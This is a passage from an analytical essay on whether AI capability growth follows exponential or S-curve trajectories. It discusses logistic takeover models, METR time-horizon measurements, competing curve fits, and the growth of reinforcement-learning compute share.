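Takeovers alone don't guarantee steady gains in performance. *Evolutionary Model of Moore's Law* (Kaldasch, 2014) suggests what else is needed by deriving Moore's law from a series of Fisher–Pry takeovers. In the model, each new way of making memory chips lowers the cost per unit and so replaces the previous one. Kaldasch illustrates this with the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. From 1990 to 2001, the market shares of successive disc sizes roughly followed straight lines on a logit scale. The change from 8-inch to 12-inch discs gave 125% more chips per disc and cut costs by about 20%.

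Moore's law depends on the average size of the smallest feature on the chips being sold. Each takeover lowers this average, and over many takeovers it falls exponentially toward a physical limit. Kaldasch estimates that the distance to the limit shrinks by 16% a year and that the number of transistors grows as the 2.6th power of the reduction in feature size. Far from the limit, these estimates imply that the number of transistors doubles every 20 months.

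He sets the limit at about 10 nanometres, based on the shortest usable wavelength of ultraviolet light. In his model, the doubling time lengthens to 40 months by the time features shrink to 20 nanometres. He therefore predicts a considerable slowdown within two decades. New generations would still replace old ones, but each would bring a smaller improvement.

So steady progress requires improvements of a steady size as well as regular takeovers. Kaldasch's model can't predict whether those will continue beyond his limit, which applies to one way of printing chips. A new way of making chips could remove the limit, but the model can't predict when.

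### Steps and waits

Individual technologies outside chipmaking also improve unevenly. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers 25 technologies in six markets, including computer memory, monitors, printers and car batteries. For each technology, it records the best performance of any product on sale, such as how many bytes a memory device could store per square inch.

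Their "step and wait" model holds performance constant for a time and then raises it in a jump. It predicts the size of the next jump and the wait before it from the technology's own history, and partly from the other technologies. To test it, they hid the last five years of each record and had several models forecast them. These are the median errors, on the paper's own scale:

| Model | Median error |
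|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 |
| No change | 0.24 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Bass | 0.28 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

The logistic curve did worse than a forecast of no change. When the researchers added information such as the number of competing technologies, the step-and-wait model's error fell to 0.13 and the logistic curve's rose to 0.31. But the step-and-wait model had the lowest error for only 10 of the 25 technologies.

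The steps varied greatly in size and timing, even within computer memory. Magnetic storage typically improved by about 42% every 15 months, while optical storage went almost eleven years without improving and then improved 3.6-fold. Irregular steps can also make a temporary lead look permanent. Liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years and took the lead for good in 2001.

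Some of this unevenness comes from how Sood and colleagues measured performance. They tracked the best product on sale, which improves only when a company releases a better one, so even continuous progress in the laboratory would show up as steps. The test also covers only five years, which gives a no-change forecast an advantage it would lose over thirty.

One result supports Kurzweil. Newer technologies improved faster than older ones, with a correlation of more than 0.6 between growth rate and calendar year. But many of the older technologies were lamps and batteries, and many of the newer ones stored or transmitted data. Since technologies in the same market tended to behave alike, the trend may partly reflect which markets the newer technologies came from.

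### Three waves of AI systems

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled the growth of AI as a whole as three successive logistic waves. (This is a different Jin from the one who led the handset study.) They fitted the waves to the running total of notable AI systems released between 1950 and 2023, as listed by Our World in Data. The waves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024, and ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest and that the current wave will fade around 2035–2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

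The date of the plateau follows from the fitted width of the third wave. The paper defines the width, w, as the inverse of the logistic growth rate k, and counts a wave as finished 2πw/√3, or 3.63w, after its midpoint, when it has reached 97% of its ceiling. With a w of 4.33 years, the plateau comes 15.7 years after mid-2024, in 2040. A width of 5.5 years with the same midpoint would move the date to 2044.

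The data end in 2023, when the third wave was 42% complete on the fitted curve. The forecast for its second half therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the wave will follow a symmetrical logistic curve. The fit has an R² of 0.9996, but a high R² is weak evidence when the data are a running total.

Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, industry and collaborations between the two, so we can check the forecast for internal consistency. The table gives the values for their fitted waves.

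| Series | Systems by 2023 | Final ceiling | Midpoint of latest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 261 | 346 | 2017.6 |
| Industry | 331 | 620 | 2022.8 |
| Collaborations | 175 | 289 | 2021.7 |
| Sum of the three | 768 | 1,255 | – |
| All systems together | 771 | 1,743 | 2024.5 |

The three groups account for nearly the whole list in 2023, but their separate curves forecast a total of 487 more systems after that year, compared with 973 for the combined curve.

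The midpoints conflict too. If all three groups had passed their fastest growth by late 2022, the total could not have kept accelerating until mid-2024. Both sets of curves fit the past closely, so the disagreement between them is a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrow confidence bands.

The log-periodic power law, which describes growth with oscillations that speed up, usually as a critical date approaches, fits the total almost as well as the three logistic waves. Its AIC is 168.9, against 168.6 for the waves, a difference far too small to choose between them. The three waves do have smaller percentage errors, and they fit the university series much better, with an AIC of 87 against 157. A single logistic curve (371) and a plain exponential (444) fit the total much worse. So there is good evidence against one uninterrupted exponential in the number of systems, but the total gives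 little reason to prefer logistic waves to other flexible curves.

Jin and colleagues treat the failure of the exponential as a strong argument against Kurzweil. But Kurzweil also expects a series of S-curves, and the three they fit have rising ceilings, the second about 4 times the first and the third about 26 times the second. He and Jin and colleagues disagree about whether a fourth wave will arrive in time, and the fit has no data on that. Jin and colleagues expect a breakthrough before the third wave ends, as happened twice before. Their conclusion that a technological singularity will not come soon therefore depends on a judgement about future research that does not require fitting curves.

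The list also doesn't measure capability or share. A system that barely improves on its predecessor counts the same as one that can do ten times as much. If developers released fewer but much better systems, the count would level off while performance improved faster. The count also doesn't depend on how many people use the systems.

As a cross-check, Jin and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the 2008–2023 running totals of AI papers on arXiv, where researchers post their work. The combined curve has its midpoint in late 2024 and ends in 2036, which they consider almost the same result as their first. The agreement between the two midpoints only weakly supports the plateau, because both series stop in 2023 and both forecasts assume a symmetrical curve.

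The forecasts of paper counts are at least easy to test. For computation and language, the field that includes language models, the ceiling is 34,420 papers and the midpoint is early 2022. The curve implies about 4,000 new papers in 2023 and about 2,300 in 2026, for a running total of roughly 29,000. The ceiling is wrong if a count using the same definition passes 34,420, and the midpoint is wrong if that count shows more new papers in 2026 than in 2023. The steep rise in AAAI titles about large language models after 2023 suggests that the forecast may be wrong, but those titles come from a single conference and cover a narrower subject, so they can't replace a count of the arXiv papers.

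## Is measured AI capability already bending into an S-curve?

Forecasting AI capability requires a measure of what the systems can do, rather than how many there are. The best-known measure shows no bend so far. In February 2026 three researchers argued that it had already passed the steepest point of an S-curve, but the leading models since then have done far better than their curve allowed. A later bend is still possible, but it will be hard to see because the tests are running short of hard enough tasks.

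### Scores that have to level off

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, is a recent example of a test whose scores had to flatten near 100% whatever happened to ability. The best AI system solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. (The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the set in between. It now has 43 problems instead of 50.)

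The logit of the score rose from −2.94 to 3.71 in 14 months. If ability, measured by that logit, rose at a constant rate and continued to do so, the score would gain 54 points in the first seven months, 38 in the next seven and 2 in the seven after that. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Each problem is worth 2.3 points, so the test also can't distinguish a system slightly better than Astra from a much better one.

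When a test saturates in this way, researchers write a harder one. But as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, scores on different tests don't form a long-term trend.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure that has no built-in maximum. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. METR pays skilled professionals to do computing tasks as fast as they can, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI system then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits the equation

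p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the system's chance of success, t is the length of the task for a human, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the system succeeds half the time. With an h of 2 hours and a β of 1, it completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

This equation is also a logistic curve, but it describes tasks of different lengths at a single date, so it doesn't show whether h follows an S-curve over time.

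METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The human times are for someone new to the project, who takes longer than an experienced employee. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do half of every kind of two-hour task.

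Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that on a revised set of tasks, METR's doubling time is 196 days for 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). Since 2024 it has been 89 days, but some of that speed comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the revised set, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The change in tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

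### The argument that growth is already slowing

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a single logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and finds an inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve to earlier data, but found an inflection point far in the future.

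Ge and colleagues date the inflection to early June 2025 but don't state the ceiling, which can be estimated because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it inflects. According to the forum user tdko, METR's horizons for the models on either side of that date were 1 hour 32 minutes (o3, April 2025) and 1 hour 50 minutes (Grok 4, July 2025). The curve typically differs from the data by about five minutes, so it must have been near 1 hour 43 minutes at the inflection, which puts the ceiling at roughly three and a half hours.

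Ge and colleagues' method gives most of the weight to the latest models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. If a curve puts GPT-4's 4-minute horizon at 2 minutes, the squared error is 4. If it puts GPT-5's 137-minute horizon 10% too low, the squared error is 188, or 47 times as much. Their fit therefore depends mainly on the last few models, whose horizons rose almost in a straight line when measured in hours, and the middle of an S-curve fits a straight line well.

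The table gives the typical error of each curve that they compared, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves, for base and reasoning ability | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials | 54 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence about the shape of growth. METR's exponential is the two-exponential model with reasoning's contribution set to zero, so the two-exponential model would have fit at least as well if Ge and colleagues had fitted both by the same rule. Its typical error is instead three times as large, so the differences in error must come at least partly from how they fitted each curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

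Their second model treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying language model can do:

h = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

Here b is base ability, r is reasoning ability (zero for models without reasoning training), and the two γs are constants. Both abilities follow logistic curves over time, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models improved exponentially until scaling them up became too expensive, and reasoning, which developers adopted very quickly in 2025, kept overall growth going. The account also implies that the horizon will level off without another breakthrough.

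Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about S-curves that are multiplied together, rather than added as in Kurzweil's cascade. It covers k logistic curves of equal steepness, with inflection points spaced evenly in time. Before the first inflection, their product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single curve. Each inflection then lowers the growth rate by roughly that of one curve, so with three curves it falls from 3 times the single-curve rate to 2, then to 1, then towards 0. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

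The theorem shows that capability must level off if it is the product of a fixed number of S-curves. That number is an assumption, so the theorem can't show that reasoning is the last curve. The theorem also assumes that every curve grows from the start, which means the overall growth rate can only fall, but METR's estimates show it rising. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because reasoning switches on partway through, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

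Ge and colleagues say they mainly want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They add that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts, but it mentions no new fit.

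### What later models did

Here are METR's estimates from GPT-5 onward.

| Model | METR's estimate published | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 h |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h |

Claude Opus 4.5, at five hours, was already above the estimated ceiling of three and a half hours. Ge and colleagues did not include this result, although METR published it on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their preprint. Because the fit depends so heavily on the latest models, adding it would probably have moved the inflection point considerably.

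Ge and colleagues used METR's first task set, and the revised set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. For a fair comparison, their ceiling should rise by the same proportion, to about 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 alone does not quite rule out the single S-curve. Mythos's horizon is at least three times the adjusted ceiling, which makes the single S-curve very hard to defend.

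The model with two S-curves also looks too low. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and then flattens, and the original exponential was already too low by February. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level, they would have reached about 4 hours that month, or a little over 6 on the revised tasks, but Opus 4.6 was at about 12. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

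Some evidence also points against a plateau in base ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra has a horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it doesn't write out its reasoning. Earlier in 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks. It also doesn't quite measure base ability as Ge and colleagues meant it, because reasoning training may improve a model even when it answers directly.

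### Running out of long tasks

The time horizon has no upper limit, but the longest task in METR's set takes about 30 hours. To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and others that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so little was left to set an upper bound on the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

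The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR estimated in early 2026 that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. The times for the rest were estimates, which can be very inaccurate.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every task equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But the slope would also change if METR happened to hire stronger people for the harder tasks,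 a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks, which had automatic scoring, few resource limits and little penalty for mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. AI could improve exponentially on these tasks and much more slowly on others.

### Four shapes for the same data

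Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested whether one shape of growth fits METR's data better than others. The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty together. Unlike METR's method, it allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss fitted four versions of the model, in which ability over time followed a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

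All four fitted about equally well and scored very similarly at predicting held-out results, but their forecasts differed. The table gives the average date at which each version reaches two levels.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
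| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

So the data, which ran to GPT-5.2, could not rule out a ceiling. They didn't show any slowing either, since the power law could bend in either direction and the fitted one bent upward. A METR researcher replied that including AI models going back to 2019 might separate the curves better, but when Moss added them, the curves' scores moved even closer together.

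Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons (the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time) were about ten times too long. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They traced part of the gap to tasks whose human times are only estimates. Correcting even a tenfold error would delay Moss's forecasts by only a year or two in most cases, because it would lower the whole trend line but barely change its slope.

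### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked their predictions against later results, and repeated this after adding each new data point. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

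Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described these best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

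This is good evidence that growth had not slowed by early 2026, and it comes from checking predictions against later data, which Ge and colleagues did not attempt. But none of the eight curves can level off. Five can only stay straight or steepen, one is a straight line, and the other two allow at most a change of slope. The test could therefore detect an acceleration much more easily than an approaching ceiling.

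The two lines also resemble the account by Ge and colleagues, in which reasoning is a separate source of progress. The dispute is over what happens to the reasoning line next. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing. A developer can increase that part tenfold without spending much more overall while it is small, but after it becomes large it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

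### Is each doubling equally hard?

The equation behind METR's chart treats every doubling of a task's length as an equal step in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead fitted a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI, using results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They tested their models on families of tasks left out of the fit, and the models did better than METR's approach on all of the paper's 12 measures of accuracy.

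The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

They also found that repeated attempts add less information than METR's method assumes. If attempts were independent, a system would pass all its attempts at a task or fail them all about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time.

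Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, with suitable units, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. But they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty may change for tasks longer than those in the current set, so the chart could bend because of the tasks alone. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours turned out to be equally hard for AI, a small improvement in ability would carry a system's horizon across the whole range, and the chart would show a sudden leap. If difficulty instead rose very steeply beyond 50 hours, the horizon would seem to stall while ability kept improving at its old rate.

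### Results from November 2026

METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

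Earlier that month, METR had reported on progress inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That estimate includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster by comparison.

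Evidence from real work is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October they did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

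Progress looks slower at a higher standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both results can be true if agents are getting much better at occasionally finishing a long task while remaining unreliable on fairly short ones. Five months is too short to tell a lasting slowdown from a temporary one.

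### Alexander's rule for unexplained trends

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. He agrees that it does, but not necessarily at the time of the analysis. He gives two examples from outside AI of forecasters predicting a slowdown too early. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that yearly additions of solar power would level off. In both cases the trend continued for years.

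The best way to forecast a bend, he says, is to understand what drives the trend. Failing that, he suggests Lindy's law, the assumption that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. He counts AI's rapid improvement from 2019, which gives another seven years as the middle estimate. In the version of the rule he uses, the chance that a trend of age t ends within the next s years is

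s / (t + s)

With t at 7 and s at 2, the chance is 22%.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says we should count from the last *change* in the trend, which Epoch AI's analysis dates to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The current trend is then about two years old, so the rule implies a 50% chance of another change within the next two years. The rule doesn't predict whether that change will be a slowdown or an acceleration, and the last one was an acceleration.

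The history of chip density is a useful check on the rule. Burg and Ausubel describe six waves of growth, each with a rise lasting roughly six years. Five years into one of these rises, a forecaster using the rule would have predicted five more years of growth, when about one remained. The rule would have worked much better for the whole series, since density kept rising for decades. A forecaster can't use the rule to determine whether AI's current growth is one wave or a series of them.

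The rule also always fails near the end of a trend. If a trend lasts 20 years and someone applies the rule every year, it predicts too little remaining time in the first ten years and too much in the last ten. The rule is a reasonable default, but it gives no warning of a bend. The trend's survival so far is also a weak test of the rule, because the rule gives the trend a 93% chance of lasting another six months if we measure from 2019, and an 80% chance if we measure from late 2024.

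### Why a missed date doesn't rule out a bend

The failure of the S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 is evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but early data hardly constrain higher ceilings. With a horizon of 16 hours and a ceiling of 160 hours, about a month of work, logistic growth would so far have slowed by only 10%. The doubling time would have lengthened from 131 days to 146, well inside METR's interval of 107 to 161. With a ceiling of 1,600 hours, it would be 132 days.

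METR argues against fitting logistic curves to its data for this reason. Because of the same insensitivity, the good fit of an exponential is no evidence against a ceiling at a month or a year of work.

Alexander's examples also include trends that did bend. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off in the past year, after a long series of incorrect forecasts that it was about to.

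A bend could come from slower growth in computing power as easily as from a method reaching its limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power grew half as fast and nothing else changed, the horizon would grow 27% more slowly, and its doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 180. Progress would still be exponential, so even a clear slowdown would not prove that capability was approaching a ceiling.

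Evidence of a ceiling would be convincing if the doubling time kept getting longer on a task set with many tasks that the best systems still fail. Other measures, such as the Capabilities Index, would also have to slow, because a single task set can produce a bend by itself.

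## What would logistic takeovers imply for the pace of AI progress?

Knowing exactly how fast a new AI method is spreading can still leave us with little idea of how fast AI is improving. Fisher and Pry wrote that the speed of a substitution is "not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance" (quoted in Coccia, 2018, *Measurement of the Evolution of Technology*). It measures how unevenly matched the two competing technologies are.

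The substitution rate k measures how fast a new technology takes share from an old one, which can differ from how fast either improves. Detergent displaced soap more than six times as fast as synthetic rubber displaced natural rubber, but that doesn't mean detergent was improving six times as fast as synthetic rubber. If two rival AI methods both double in performance every year and stay equally attractive, neither gains share, so k is zero despite very rapid progress. And k can be large when neither method is improving, if one is much cheaper.

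### Frontier and average

A takeover raises the average capability of the systems people use, but the frontier, meaning the capability of the best system, rises only when developers build something better. Suppose the old method has a capability of 1 and the new one a capability of 4, so the frontier is at 4 throughout the takeover. If the new method's share is f, the average capability is 1 + 3f. The average rises from 1.3 to 3.7 as the share goes from 10% to 90%, and it stops at 4 unless the new method improves.

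The table assumes a takeover time of four years. In the last two columns, the new method also improves by 25% a year.

| Year | Share of new method | Average, new method fixed at 4 | Average, new method improving | Frontier, new method improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 90% | 3.7 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 99% | 4.0 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 4.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |

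The improving frontier rises by 56% every two years. The average nearly triples in the first two years but rises by only 58% in the last two. Its growth slows sharply after year 4 because nearly everyone has switched, but someone who measured what people were using might conclude that the new method had little room left to improve.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make a related distinction between the date a capability first exists, the date it is in wide use and the date it visibly changes society. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers directed and checked it.) When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads much faster, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts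 no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right. Market shares are evidence about when a capability is in wide use, and much weaker evidence about the other two dates.

### A growing share of a growing budget

A takeover can affect the frontier directly if what changes hands is an input to AI development. The most important case is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Let the total budget grow at a rate g, and let s be the share of it that goes to a new training method. The method's compute is the budget times s, so its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. If s follows a logistic curve, it grows at k(1−s), and the method's compute therefore grows at

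g + k(1−s)

Growth slows from nearly g + k to g however well the method works, as sales growth does for a new product in a growing market.

The total boost from the takeover doesn't depend on k. If a method's share of compute goes from 1% to 50%, it ends up with 50 times as much compute as it would have had at its old share, whether the change takes one year or ten. A faster takeover concentrates the same boost in a shorter period, so the trend looks steeper during the takeover and the slowdown afterwards looks sharper.

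Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* applied this kind of argument to reinforcement learning (RL) in 2025. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only the RL stage. Total training compute for the leading models was growing only about fourfold a year. RL compute could grow faster than that while it was a small part of the total, but Epoch AI expected the two growth rates to converge, perhaps within a year, and thought this might slow progress in reasoning models.

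Tenfold growth in four months is a continuous rate of 6.9 a year, and fourfold growth in a year is a g of 1.39. The difference, k, is about 5.5, which gives a takeover time of under ten months.

| RL's share of training compute | Time for RL compute to grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 4.3 months |
| 50% | 6.7 months |
| 90% | 14 months |
| Nearly 100% | 20 months |

Epoch AI also gives a slightly higher figure for the growth of total compute since 2020, about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the value in the last row would be 17 months.

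How much this matters for capability depends on what the extra compute buys. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and found that the fraction of the possible gain achieved with compute C was close to

1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

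where C_mid is the compute that yields half of the gain and B sets how steep the curve is. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. If RL compute grows at a steady rate r, the score therefore follows a logistic curve over time, with a rate of B × r. When r falls from 6.9 to 1.4, the same improvement takes five times as long.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000. But the fitted curve describes only one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. Changing the recipe to do the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. A flattening curve may therefore reflect only the limits of the current recipe.

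### How large can reinforcement learning's share get?

RL can't take over the whole compute budget, because it starts from a base model and pre-training that model also takes compute. If RL's share s levels off at L, its compute grows at g + k(1 − s/L). With L at 50%, the extra growth has halved by the time s reaches 25%.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows what RL's share of their training was at the start or is now. Even for DeepSeek's models, which are unusually well documented, the estimates are far apart. Epoch AI puts the RL stage of R1 at about 20% of the cost of pre-training, while Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. If the ceiling is 50%, the higher estimate leaves room for only a threefold boost and the lower one for a 14-fold boost. The timing depends less on the starting share, because at a k of 5.5 RL would grow from the lower share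 to the higher one in under four months.

The highest reported shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a model whose post-training used more compute than the pre-training of its base model, after a 20-fold increase in RL. Cursor says additional training and RL together made up 85% of the compute for a later version, Composer 2.5, which is built on an open base model. A company that can use someone else's base model has much less reason to spend on pre-training than one that has to make its own, so these shares probably overstate the ceiling for the leading developers.

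The best share of compute for RL may also depend on the size of the budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this on small language models that play chess, because training hundreds of large models would cost too much. They trained the models on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and finally with RL on puzzles that have one correct solution. For each budget, they looked for the division of compute that led models to solve the most puzzles on the first attempt. For the smallest of the four model sizes compared, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

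If large models behave in the same way, the ceiling rises as budgets grow, and RL compute can grow faster than the budget for longer than the simple formula implies. Shen and colleagues also found that RL improved faster in models with more pre-training, both in chess and in a smaller experiment with mathematics, so the two stages are partly complements. The best split between them also depends on the goal. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed to succeed only once, more pre-training was often the better use of compute. A developer that wants reliable answers should therefore give RL a larger share than one that mainly wants its model to solve something new occasionally.

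Even the budget is hard to define. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of research compute at all three companies it compared, so a developer could keep expanding RL for a while by running fewer experiments. Final runs also don't grow smoothly, and g for final runs is negative in a year when they shrink, as they did from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that OpenAI chose the smaller run partly because scaling up post-training would have taken too long under market pressure.

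### Did growth slow in 2026?

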